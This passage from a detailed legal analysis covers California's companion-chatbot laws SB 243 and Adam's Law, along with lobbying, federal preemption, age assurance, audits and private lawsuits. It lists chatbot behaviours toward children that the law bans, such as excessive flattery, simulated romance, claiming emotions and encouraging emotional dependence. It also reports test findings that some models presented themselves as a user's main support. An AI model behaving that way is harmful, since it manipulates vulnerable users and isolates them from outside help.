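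Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on 18 March. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about whether the company had helped write the bills. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project accused technology lobbyists of supplying entire bills and then using other groups to simulate local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, which counts Google and OpenAI among its members, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google consistently asks legislators for the same individual provisions.

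The similar wording suggests a common source but does not identify it. Shared text is also normal in state politics. Washington's exclusions for games and smart speakers come almost word for word from SB 243. Consumer groups also wrote a template for legislators, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which was drafted largely from existing laws and bills and designed to survive constitutional challenges. A better objection to the industry-backed bills is their content, especially the exemption for chatbots inside other services. A 14-year-old can become attached to a character in a social media app as easily as to one in a separate app.

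The industry also complained about definitions. In 2025 the head of the Chamber of Progress argued that almost any AI tool would fit AB 1064's description of a companion, as Lima-Strong reported. In 2026 Bagchi said that nobody can verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition answered that narrow standards let companies ignore children whose age they can easily guess.

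All of the six states except Arizona enacted chatbot laws. In Colorado, a Senate committee amended the bill in May to exempt chatbots inside other software, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) withheld the exemption from social media features and from anything designed to simulate emotional companionship. According to Murray's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*, some safety advocates still thought the final bill was too weak. It passed with members of both parties voting for and against it.

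### Kentucky's suit under general consumer law

States can also act without a chatbot law. In early 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies under the state's existing consumer protection and privacy laws. The complaint alleges that the company called Character.AI safe and suitable for children when it was not, and failed to tell parents that characters could assure a child they were real. Kentucky also objects to characters labelled as psychologists and doctors. It is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged conduct. Two defence lawyers at O'Melveny, writing for Bloomberg Government, call the complaint a template for other states.

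General consumer law lets an attorney general act immediately and seek large penalties. But the state usually has to prove that a practice was unfair or deceptive, which can take years of argument about what the company said and what parents believed. SB 243 avoids some of those disputes because it requires specific measures, such as a self-harm protocol, and it is easier to establish whether an operator has one. Character Technologies' bankruptcy is another obstacle, because a state can generally continue a consumer protection case against a bankrupt company but has to wait with other creditors to collect any money.

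### The executive order of December 2025

While states were writing these laws, the White House was trying to discourage state regulation of AI. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify burdensome state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also asked White House advisers to draft a bill that would replace state AI laws with a national framework.

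The order bars the advisers from proposing to preempt state laws that protect children, but this restriction concerns the proposed bill and does not clearly restrain the task force. It is also uncertain how much of SB 243 would count as child safety law. The reminders for known minors would, but the self-harm protocol and the general AI notice also protect adults.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the federal government needs a statute, a valid regulation made under a statute, or a court ruling that the state law violates the Constitution or existing federal law. SB 243 was still in effect almost nine months after the order, when Tobey and colleagues published their comparison.

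The pressure did affect another kind of state law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced an earlier act on algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment of people by automated decisions). The order had criticised such laws, and a federal lawsuit challenged Colorado's on constitutional grounds. The court paused enforcement without ruling on whether the act was constitutional, because legislators were likely to replace it. Protecting children from chatbots was evidently easier to defend than regulating automated decisions, since the legislature passed its chatbot law in the same session by 24 votes to 11 in the Senate and 42 to 22 in the House.

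### Bills in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. When the idea returned in November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government.

Other federal bills would regulate chatbots directly. The strictest is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would require AI disclosures and prohibit companies from providing AI companions to minors, which SB 243 allows. Senator Jon Husted has proposed the CHAT Act, and the SAFE Bots Act is part of a larger package, the KIDS Act. The bipartisan CHATBOT Act focuses on parental oversight, according to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions*.

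The GUARD Act had not reached the Senate floor when the ABA Journal covered it in the months after the executive order. In June 2026, MultiState described comprehensive federal AI legislation as stalled. On 1 September, Tobey and colleagues wrote that Congress was still considering several proposals on AI and chatbots.

### One national rule or many state rules

The best argument for a national rule is that a chatbot serves the whole country. An operator must now decide whether its assistant is a companion under at least three kinds of definition, and whether the operator knows, should suspect or must estimate each user's age. It may also need to know which state each user is in, which means collecting more data about people who are confiding in the chatbot. Large companies can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a startup with six employees may not be able to. If companies respond by applying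 the strictest rule everywhere, one state's legislators end up setting policy for people in other states, who cannot vote for them.

Child safety is also an argument for a national rule. By Tobey and colleagues' count, 38 states had no companion chatbot law, so a child's protection depends on where the family lives. A federal rule could cover children in every state, and the GUARD Act shows that it need not be weaker than California's law.

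Supporters of state action can answer that the states acted while Congress did not. California enacted SB 243 less than a year after Megan Garcia sued. If Congress had barred state rules in 2025, as the moratorium proposed, no law would have required operators to keep a self-harm protocol for companion chatbots. Legislators can also learn from other states' laws. Oregon's rule for users who keep talking about suicide improves on SB 243. Washington chose hourly reminders and California chose three-hourly ones, so researchers will be able to compare the two.

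The burden on companies is also smaller than one might expect from the number of laws. All 12 states require an AI disclosure and a crisis protocol, and an operator can satisfy most of the reminder rules by showing a reminder every hour. The differences over definitions and age are harder to reconcile, and they are the strongest argument for a national standard. But Congress could set minimum duties and let states add to them, which would protect children nationwide without removing any of California's requirements. This would be less helpful to companies that mainly want a single set of rules.

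### What a federal law would need to say to displace SB 243

Without a preemption clause, a federal chatbot law would normally displace SB 243 only if a company could not obey both laws, if SB 243 obstructed the federal law's purpose, or if Congress had clearly taken over the whole subject. The GUARD Act's ban on companions for minors, for example, would not by itself make it impossible to obey both laws, because a company could exclude minors under federal law and still keep a self-harm protocol for adults under California's.

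A statute meant to displace all of SB 243 would need several things:

- **An explicit bar.** It would have to say that states may not adopt or enforce certain laws. A statement that federal duties are a minimum would have the opposite effect.
- **A subject that includes companion chatbots.** The 2025 moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems, which would have caught SB 243. A bar on state rules about training the most powerful models would not.
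- **No broad exemption for child safety.** An exemption for laws protecting minors would probably save the duties toward known minors. The parties would then have to argue about the protocol, the general notice and the yearly reports, which also concern adults.
- **Words that reach private lawsuits.** SB 243 depends on injured people suing. If Congress barred only enforcement by state officials, they could argue that their own claims survive.

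Federal bills to override state AI laws often preserve laws that apply to everyone, such as negligence and product liability. That exception would not protect SB 243, which applies only to AI, but it would let families like the Raines continue with claims they have already brought under those general laws. SB 243 also has a severability clause, so if Congress displaced only one of its duties, the others could remain in force.

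## September 2026: Adam's Law replaces the rules for minors

On 5 January 2026, four days after SB 243 took effect, Padilla rewrote an unrelated bill, SB 300, to tighten the law's rules for known minors. Common Sense Media and OpenAI were planning rival ballot measures on children and chatbots, and Newsom had promised to work on a further bill when he vetoed AB 1064. Newsom signed that bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It was one of 13 laws covered in LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package also restricted teenagers' use of "addictive" social media.

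### SB 300 passes the Senate and then stops

SB 300 would have required operators to prevent sexually explicit exchanges with known minors, whether written or visual, while SB 243 requires only reasonable measures, mainly against images. The confusion over whether SB 300 also lowered the knowledge standard probably came from its official digest, which used "constructive knowledge" where the bill's text used "actual knowledge". A court would have applied the text, so the standard would most likely have stayed the same.

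TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA called the bill premature because nobody had yet seen how SB 243 worked in practice. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's floor analysis, they said that liability for a single failure could amount to "a de facto strict liability regime". The committee had answered in July that if companies faced that much liability, there were significant questions about whether their products were safe for minors. That answer is only partly fair. A chatbot that often sends explicit messages to children is unsafe, but a strict rule would treat a company with one failure in ten million conversations much like a company with no safeguards at all.

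The Senate passed SB 300 38 to 0 on 26 January, and an Assembly committee approved it 13 to 0 in August. On 30 August Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where legislators put bills they do not intend to vote on. Voting for the two-year session ended the next day, so SB 300 died without an Assembly floor vote. The most likely reason for dropping it is that by then SB 1119 was set to delete the subsection SB 300 would have amended.

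### Two ballot measures become one

In California, people who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law or constitutional amendment directly to voters. OpenAI's proposal largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on the AI systems that children could use, according to CalMatters. Under each proposal, the measure with more "yes" votes would win if both passed.

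On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have amended the state constitution. It would have required age assurance, banned targeted advertising to children and banned sharing their data without a parent's consent, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said in a statement from the group that the merger avoided confusing voters and that the group would pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot". The alliance was unexpected. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the 2025 bill that Common Sense Media sponsored and Newsom vetoed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*.

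Padilla welcomed the agreement but objected to putting the rules in the constitution. In a statement from his office, he argued that chatbots change quickly and that constitutional rules would be unnecessarily hard to revise. He also wanted public hearings, which an initiative does not require. One critic quoted by LAist suspected that OpenAI wanted the rules to be hard to revise, since later changes would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Other advocates guessed that OpenAI feared a ban like Australia's, which keeps children under 16 off social media.

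The two-thirds rule would not have stopped SB 1119, which passed with far more than two-thirds support. It would have mattered more for contested details, where a few companies can often persuade a third of one house to oppose them.

More than two dozen organisations, including Encode AI, the Center for Humane Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee while legislators worked on a bill. According to a report carried by MEXC, they complained that the committee's ballot measure defined harm too narrowly, limited enforcement and made it harder for families to sue. Both of the measure's sponsors later supported SB 1119.

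### How SB 1119 grew stricter and then narrower

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026 with only a statement of intent and added the full text on 25 March. Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan advanced a companion bill, AB 2023, which the Assembly passed 66 to 8 in May. Padilla had that bill moved to the inactive file on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023*, and the three legislators went ahead with SB 1119 alone.

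The versions collected by CalMatters show that the March text already included age verification, limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, independent audits and punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish a defendant. In April Padilla added an option for operators to apply the child protections to every user instead of checking ages.

The version of 17 August was stricter in most respects. It added a duty of care, a general obligation to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". The covered harms include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The version also added bans on simulated romance and excessive flattery. Eleven days later, a last round of amendments removed the duty of care and much else.

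| Subject | Text of 17 August | Text of 28 August, which became law |
|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | Ensure that the chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of a covered harm | Deleted |
| Damages for families | Actual and punitive | Actual only |
| Warning a linked parent | Within 12 hours if the operator knows or should know of conversations related to suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable after a credible and imminent threat; a direct connection to a helpline is an alternative |
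| Conversation records | All of a child's conversations, for as long as the chatbot is in use plus ten years | Conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, for at least three years |
| After a death or serious self-harm | Tell a parent, local authorities and the attorney general within 12 hours | Tell a parent as soon as practicable |
| Children's custom instructions to the chatbot | Blocked by default | No rule |
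| First audit | By 1 July 2027 | By 1 January 2029, with smaller operators exempt until 2032 |
| Audit results | Full report to the attorney general and a redacted copy online | Summary to the attorney general and a shorter one online |
| Outside researchers | May request anonymised audit data | Deleted |

The duty of care mattered because a list of banned behaviours covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. If a new feature harmed children in an unforeseen way, a family could have sued under the duty even if the operator had followed every specific rule. The family can still sue for ordinary negligence, since Adam's Law adds to older law instead of replacing it. That older law also allows punitive damages if the family proves malice, oppression or fraud. But the family would first have to persuade a court that negligence law covers the chatbot, a question the statutory duty would have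 settled.

Some of the deletions probably made the law better. The rule on records would have created a ten-year archive of everything children told chatbots, most of it unrelated to any danger, and a leak could have exposed all of it. A duty to notify police within 12 hours might have discouraged some teenagers from mentioning self-harm. The weaker audit rules are harder to defend on those grounds, because an auditor's report need not identify any child.

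The August negotiators also added a ban on chatbots claiming to a child that they are "capable of emotion". The final text no longer separately bans expressing emotional attachment to a child, but a chatbot that says it would miss a child is arguably claiming to be capable of emotion.

### Who supported the final bill

The Assembly passed SB 1119 by 69 votes to 4 on 31 August, and the Senate accepted the amended text the same day by 39 to 0. In *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, Wicks said the bill's authors had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". Bauer-Kahan accused technology companies of putting profit ahead of children's safety. Padilla hoped the bill would become a national blueprint. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son the law is named after, called it "a serious and much needed step forward".

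Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, which had both withdrawn their support for SB 243 in its last week, supported SB 1119. Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* praised the bills for addressing how companies design chatbots. The group especially valued the audits, because companies "cannot be trusted to grade their own homework".

OpenAI also supported the bill. Its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), is dated 28 August, the day legislators adopted the narrower text. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the company had taken part in the negotiations, which were sometimes heated. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that separate state laws on AI would cause confusion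 and cost too much to follow.

No one has shown that OpenAI got any particular provision deleted. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman had tried to lobby Newsom shortly before the vote, but that it was unclear whether he had influenced the text. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week. Supporting the bill also demanded less of OpenAI than it would have of a smaller company, because OpenAI had been running ChatGPT for Teens since 18 August and already predicted users' ages.

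A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, calling its requirements too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final amendments addressed part of each complaint, but CalMatters still lists the Chamber, TechNet and the American Innovators Network as opponents.

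The Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that campaigns against excessive litigation, objected mainly to the audits. It argued that auditors need clear standards and that even academic researchers disagree about how technology affects children. It also said European rules had already trapped companies in costly and almost continuous audits.

The privacy and child-advocacy groups on record mostly wanted a stronger bill. In the summer, Oakland Privacy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective offered to support the bill if amendments strengthened it. By the final vote, Parent Collective opposed it. EFF, which had opposed SB 243 on free speech grounds, does not appear on CalMatters' list for either side.

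### How operators will learn users' ages

SB 243 protects minors only if the operator knows their age, and it does not require operators to ask. Adam's Law requires every operator either to determine each user's age or to treat every user as a child.

To determine ages, operators must first use the system created by the Digital Age Assurance Act, which Wicks wrote in 2025. As Eichen and Leong explain, it works in three steps:

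1. When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the user's age.
2. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request an age signal from the operating system or app store.
3. The signal gives only an age bracket, which can be under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult.

The developer then has actual knowledge of the user's age bracket, even if no employee looked at the signal. The signal contains only the bracket, so the developer does not need to see a passport or a face. This is better than having every app collect its own proof of age.

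The signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the device, and it may be missing when people use chatbots through a web browser, as many do. An operator that can't get an age from the signal must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, under which a company must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The attorney general proposed detailed rules for that law in May 2026 and was due to finish them by the end of the year. The draft accepts face-based age estimates, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor. It does not accept a user's own statement or an age limit in the terms of service.

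Families that set up their children's devices carefully will gain the most from Adam's Law. The 13-year-old in the earlier example joins a companion app with an adult's birth date. If her father set up her phone and entered her real age, the operator will receive the bracket for ages 13 to 15 and must treat her as a child, whatever she types into the app. If she set up the phone herself and gave the same false age, the operator will receive the adult bracket. If she uses the website, the draft rules don't let the operator simply accept the birth date she enters.

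The adults who lose privacy are mainly those who use a browser, because they may have to show a face or a document before an operator will treat them as adults. Industry groups raised this concern about SB 243 in 2025. An operator can avoid age checks by giving every user the protections for children, but adults would then have the same time limits and no chatbot memory until the operator actually knew they were adults. That would be unworkable for most general assistants, but it suits a homework tutor or another product made mostly for children.

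Operators that exclude children must still determine users' ages and publish a general description of how they do it, but the rules on design, parental controls and audits do not apply to them. Anthropic will have to determine ages if Claude is a companion chatbot, and prosecutors can enforce that duty. Forlini therefore goes slightly too far in writing that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18.

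### Time limits, memory and parental controls

From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must start every child's account with four settings: at most one hour in a continuous session, at most two hours a day, no push notifications and no persistent conversational memory (using earlier conversations in later ones). A parent with a linked account can change any of these settings. If no parent account is linked, nobody can.

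The two-hour daily limit replaces a reminder that many heavy users never saw. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours without a break gets no reminder under SB 243, but under Adam's Law the app must end the session after one hour. The statute does not say how long the child must wait before starting another session, so the daily limit may restrict use more than the session limit does. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child can spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then open another's.

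If ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, time spent using it for homework also counts towards the two-hour limit, just as time spent confiding in it does. OpenAI told Forlini that most teenagers use ChatGPT for specific projects, so some families will probably raise the limit to make room for them, which will also allow more time for everything else.

Legislators made an exception to the memory setting for users aged 16 and 17, who can return to a stored conversation as long as the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. The operator can turn on memory by default for these users if it has effective controls, for example to stop the chatbot from returning to topics identified as risky for children. Information needed for a child's safety does not count as memory at any age, so an operator can keep notes about an earlier crisis.

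Parents must also be able to block access completely for a child under 16. Operators must promote the controls to parents with reminders and tutorials. By 1 January 2028 and every two years after, they must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

Adam's Law also bars operators from selling personal information that they gather from a child through the chatbot, or using it to target advertisements in the chat. They may still show labelled advertisements based on the child's age, general location and device, and on interests in products that the child expresses during the session. For example, a 14-year-old who asks about running shoes could see an advertisement for them.

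### What the chatbot must do in a crisis and may not do at all

Like SB 243, Adam's Law requires a crisis referral. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach the 988 lifeline or an equivalent service. The operator may not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child if it notifies a parent.

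Padilla's office described this as a requirement to notify a parent, but the statute lets the operator choose the helpline instead. A parent could then learn of the crisis only after serious self-harm, when a separate section requires the operator to tell them if practicable. Allowing this choice is defensible for children who are afraid of their parents, but for others, a parent at home may be able to help sooner than a helpline counselor.

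Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. They include:

- encouraging self-harm, drinking, drug use, disordered eating or serious harm to others;
- trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device;
- discouraging the child from telling a professional or suitable adult about a health or safety concern;
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
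- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- expressing or simulating romantic interest;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support;
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context;
- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

This list would cover a character that begs a 15-year-old not to log off, which SB 243 allows. It would also cover written romantic role-play. The old ban on unpredictable rewards did not return, although a reward meant to encourage frequent visits by a child might count as a suggestion that the child needs to come back.

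The rule on sexual material covers text, which SB 243's does not, but it may leave out some explicit images that SB 243 covers. It refers to "obscene matter" and child sexual abuse material, and obscenity is a demanding legal standard that excludes work with serious literary or scientific value. The ban on simulated romance will cover many of the cases that fall short of obscenity, but a court may have to decide the rest.

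The rule on emotional support will be difficult to apply when a child is in distress. It prohibits chatbots from encouraging reliance, but they can still comfort a child. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, however, models that stopped recommending outside help tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. A chatbot that did this with a child could violate the rule.

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of similar behaviour. Adam's Law lets companies offer such a chatbot if they take reasonable measures against the behaviour, so an occasional failure does not by itself break the law.

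### Risk assessments and audits

Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risks to children, document how it tested for each covered harm and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The final text dropped a requirement to do this for existing chatbots by 1 July 2027. A company that changed nothing could avoid an assessment, but most companies update their models often enough that they will need one within months.

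Operators must publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how they prevent harm, check ages and respond to crises, but they do not have to publish the assessment.

An operator must complete its first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first offers a chatbot to the public if that is later, and then repeat the audit every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a modification that its own assessment links to increased risk for children. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the operator, and their payment may not depend on the result.

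Auditors examine whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them. This partly answers the Civil Justice Association's objection, because they do not have to decide how chatbots affect teenagers in general. It also limits what a clean audit proves, since a company could follow its policies exactly while its chatbot missed one crisis referral in four.

Until 1 January 2032, operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt. The exemption covers startups, but also most specialised companion apps. Audits will therefore cover the largest general assistants years before products like Replika, even though the companion apps did much worse in the tests by Liao and colleagues. A threshold based on the number of child users would have matched the risk better.

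The act contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another Bauer-Kahan bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. The dates and revenue threshold are the same in both. The shorter version leaves out detailed rules on auditors' independence and the requirement that the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury, presumably because AB 1405 would cover auditors.

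### The old and new rules for minors

| Subject | SB 243, section 22602(c) | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a minor | Users the operator knows are under 18 | Users the operator determines are under 18, or everyone |
| AI notice | Always | Always, in language suited to a child, and repeated periodically |
| Time | Reminder to take a break at least every three hours | Usage reminders; one hour per session and two per day unless a parent changes the limits |
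| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images and urging sexual conduct | Reasonable measures against obscene or abusive material and simulated romance |
| Flattery, guilt and dependence | No rule | Reasonable measures against several listed behaviours |
| Memory and notifications | No rule | Off by default, with an exception for memory at 16 and 17 |
| Imminent risk of suicide | No extra rule for minors | Parent notice or direct access to a helpline |
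| Outside checks | None | Audits from 2029 for large operators |
| Public enforcement | None in SB 243 | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |

The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek these penalties. Harmed children can also sue, but on narrower terms than under SB 243.

Adam's Law amends only one section of SB 243. It keeps the general notice for people who might mistake a chatbot for a human, the self-harm protocol for users of all ages, the yearly reports, the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and the right to sue over violations of the remaining duties. From July 2027, both acts' crisis rules will therefore cover a suicidal 15-year-old, but only SB 243's will cover a suicidal adult.

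### An apparent six-month gap in 2027

The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, gives different dates for removing the old rules and starting the new ones:

- 1 January 2027: Adam's Law takes effect. Section 22602(c) disappears, and the duty to determine ages begins.
- 1 July 2027: the rules on risk assessments, default settings, crises, banned behaviour, advertising and data become operative.
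- 1 January 2028: the attorney general must have a public system for complaints about companion chatbots.
- 1 January 2029: large operators must have completed their first audits.
- 1 January 2032: the audit exemption for smaller operators ends.

The act reprints section 22602 without subdivision (c) and sets no later date for that change. Eichen and Leong also write that the law takes effect in January 2027 and most of the new obligations follow in July. On a literal reading, California will have no special AI notice, break reminder or sexual-content rule for known minors during the first half of that year. This is an inference from the text, not an official interpretation.

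Operators will have to determine users' ages from January, so they will know more about which users are children than they did under SB 243. Yet for six months they would owe those children fewer specific protections than SB 243 required. An operator could perhaps avoid even the age checks by choosing to protect every user as a child, since those protections do not start until July.

The gap before July was probably an accident. Earlier versions of SB 1119 left SB 243's rules for minors in place. The deletion appeared on 17 August, after TechNet complained about overlap between the two laws, and the final Senate analysis says the amendments "strike overlapping provisions". Legislators seem not to have noticed that the two laws would not overlap until July. A court might try to read the act in a way that avoids the gap, because the act's purpose is to protect children, but judges are usually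 reluctant to add a date that the legislature left out.

Legislators have little time to repair it. Voting in the old session ended on the day SB 1119 passed, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, six months after the gap closes. An urgency bill can take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The votes on SB 1119 suggest that a short correction could get that much support if someone proposed it early in the year.

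Children may notice little difference. Companies have already built the SB 243 reminders and have few reasons to remove them for half a year. Oregon's and Washington's rules for minors begin on 1 January 2027, and a company that shows reminders there may find it simplest to show them everywhere. But if an operator turned its reminders off, children in California would no longer have a legal right to a notice every three hours, while children in Oregon, which took the rule from California, would have one.

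## The right to sue and the first court claims

SB 243 relies mainly on injured people to enforce it. Two lawsuits against Google, filed in November and December 2026, make claims under the law over harm to children. Both are at an early stage and will test parts of the statute that legislators left vague. Adam's Law adds another problem by deleting the statute's rules for known minors while such claims are pending.

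### What an injured person must prove

Section 22605 lets a person who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" sue for an injunction, damages, and reasonable legal fees and costs. Damages are the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fees matter most in small cases, since few lawyers would take a $1,000 claim unless a losing operator had to pay them. The section does not give a winning operator the same right to recover fees.

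SB 243 doesn't define "injury in fact", but the phrase also appears in California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business practices. That law, as reproduced in California Legislature's *AB 2599* (2012), requires a private claimant to have suffered injury in fact and also "lost money or property". SB 243 includes only the first condition, so claimants probably don't need to show financial loss, and severe anxiety or lost sleep could be enough. The $1,000 minimum supports this reading, because it mainly helps people whose injuries are hard to value in money.

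However, a violation by itself is not an injury. California's law on wiretapping and secret recording is much easier for claimants to use. They can recover at least $5,000 per violation even without actual damages under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 637.2*, while SB 243 has no such provision.

### Counting the violations

The statute does not define "violation" either. Suppose a user whom the operator knows to be a minor chats with a companion for ten hours without a break on each of 30 days in 2026, and the operator never shows the three-hour reminder. It should have shown three reminders a day, after three, six and nine hours, for a total of 90.

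| What counts as a violation | Number | Minimum damages |
|---|---|---|
| Each missed reminder | 90 | $90,000 |
| Each session without reminders | 30 | $30,000 |
| Each user who got no reminders | 1 | $1,000 |

The words "at least every three hours" support the highest figure, because each three-hour period creates a new duty. An operator could answer that it must provide reminders "by default", which describes a setting, so failing to build that setting was a single violation however long the child stayed online. Counting sessions is a compromise, but the text supports it less.

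The count also determines whether the family receives the minimum or its actual damages. If the child needed $40,000 of therapy because of the violations, counting reminders would entitle the family to $90,000. Counting sessions or users would entitle it to $40,000, because the actual damages would then exceed the minimum.

If an operator made the same mistake with 10,000 children who used the app this much, the minimum damages would be $10 million, $300 million or $900 million, depending on how violations are counted. But each child would need an injury that resulted from the missing reminders, and having to show this child by child makes it harder to bring a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many.

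### What injury the missing reminders caused

Chatting for ten hours a day would probably harm a child's sleep and schoolwork. To recover damages, the family would also have to show that reminders would have reduced that harm. The family could present evidence that the child usually stopped when another app suggested a break, or spent less time with the companion chatbot once the operator turned reminders on. A teenager who routinely dismissed similar messages would have a weaker case.

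In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label made no meaningful difference to how much a chatbot changed people's views. An operator could cite this result to argue that a child who already knew the companion was software lost nothing by not being told again. The argument is weaker for the suggestion to take a break, which could interrupt a habit even if it told the child nothing new.

The statute's wording also leaves unclear whether each violation must have caused an injury. It could mean that a person injured by any violation can collect $1,000 for each one that affected them, or that the family would have to connect each of the 90 missed reminders to some harm, which would be nearly impossible.

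Claims about a failed self-harm protocol can be easier to prove when they concern harmful content, because the family can point to what the chatbot wrote and how the user reacted. If the complaint is only that the chatbot omitted a hotline number, the family would struggle to show that the omission caused the harm, as with the reminders, because most people who see such a number don't call it.

### How public prosecutors could enforce SB 243

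SB 243 names no agency to enforce it. The Office of Suicide Prevention will receive the yearly reports from July 2027, but the law gives it no power to penalise operators that fail to file. Private lawsuits are little help in enforcing the reporting requirement, because a missing report rarely injures anyone.

Prosecutors can probably use the Unfair Competition Law instead. It prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and courts treat violations of most other laws as unlawful practices. The attorney general, district attorneys, and some county and city lawyers can sue under it without showing that anyone suffered an injury. They can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each missed reminder in the example as a separate violation, the maximum would be $225,000.

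Prosecutors have a stronger argument for bringing unfair competition claims based on SB 243 than operators have against them. Operators could object that legislators chose to let injured people enforce the law and deliberately left officials out. But section 22606 makes SB 243's remedies cumulative with those under other law, and California courts generally allow unfair competition claims based on another statute unless that statute clearly bars them. TechNet's coalition wanted the attorney general to enforce SB 243 in place of private claimants, but if prosecutors are right, operators could face both.

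Private claimants have less to gain from the Unfair Competition Law. They can sue only if they have lost money or property, which might include a subscription fee, and they can recover what they paid but not damages for distress.

### How Adam's Law changes the remedies

Prosecutors won't need the Unfair Competition Law for violations of Adam's Law, which lets them directly seek penalties of up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child. Setting penalties per child leaves less room for disputes over how to count violations. Some disputes may remain, because a committee summary of an earlier draft described the limits as applying to each violation as well as each child.

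Families get less under the enacted text, which lets them recover actual damages but sets no $1,000 minimum. A child must have suffered "actual harm" because of a violation, and a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf. According to Padilla's office, the private right to sue covers violations related to crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings and harmful outputs, so a family apparently could not sue an operator merely for skipping an audit.

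If the ten-hour sessions happened in autumn 2027, a family with $40,000 in therapy bills could still recover that money by proving that the operator's failure to enforce the time limits made the therapy necessary. A family whose child lost sleep but needed no treatment would have to persuade a court to put a value on the harm. SB 243's minimum damages spare such families that effort, which may be why operators disliked them. When each child's loss is small, the new law relies more on prosecutors to deter companies, so deterrence will depend largely on how many cases prosecutors have the time and money to bring.

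The $1,000 minimum still applies to violations of SB 243's remaining duties, so the family of a suicidal 15-year-old who never received a crisis referral could claim under both laws. However, a court would not normally compensate them twice for the same loss.

### *Emma v. Google*

In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google in Santa Clara County Superior Court. They call her Emma to protect her identity. *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers at EdTech Law Center, describes months of her conversations with AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature of Google Search that runs on the company's Gemini model. Emma used it on a school-issued laptop.

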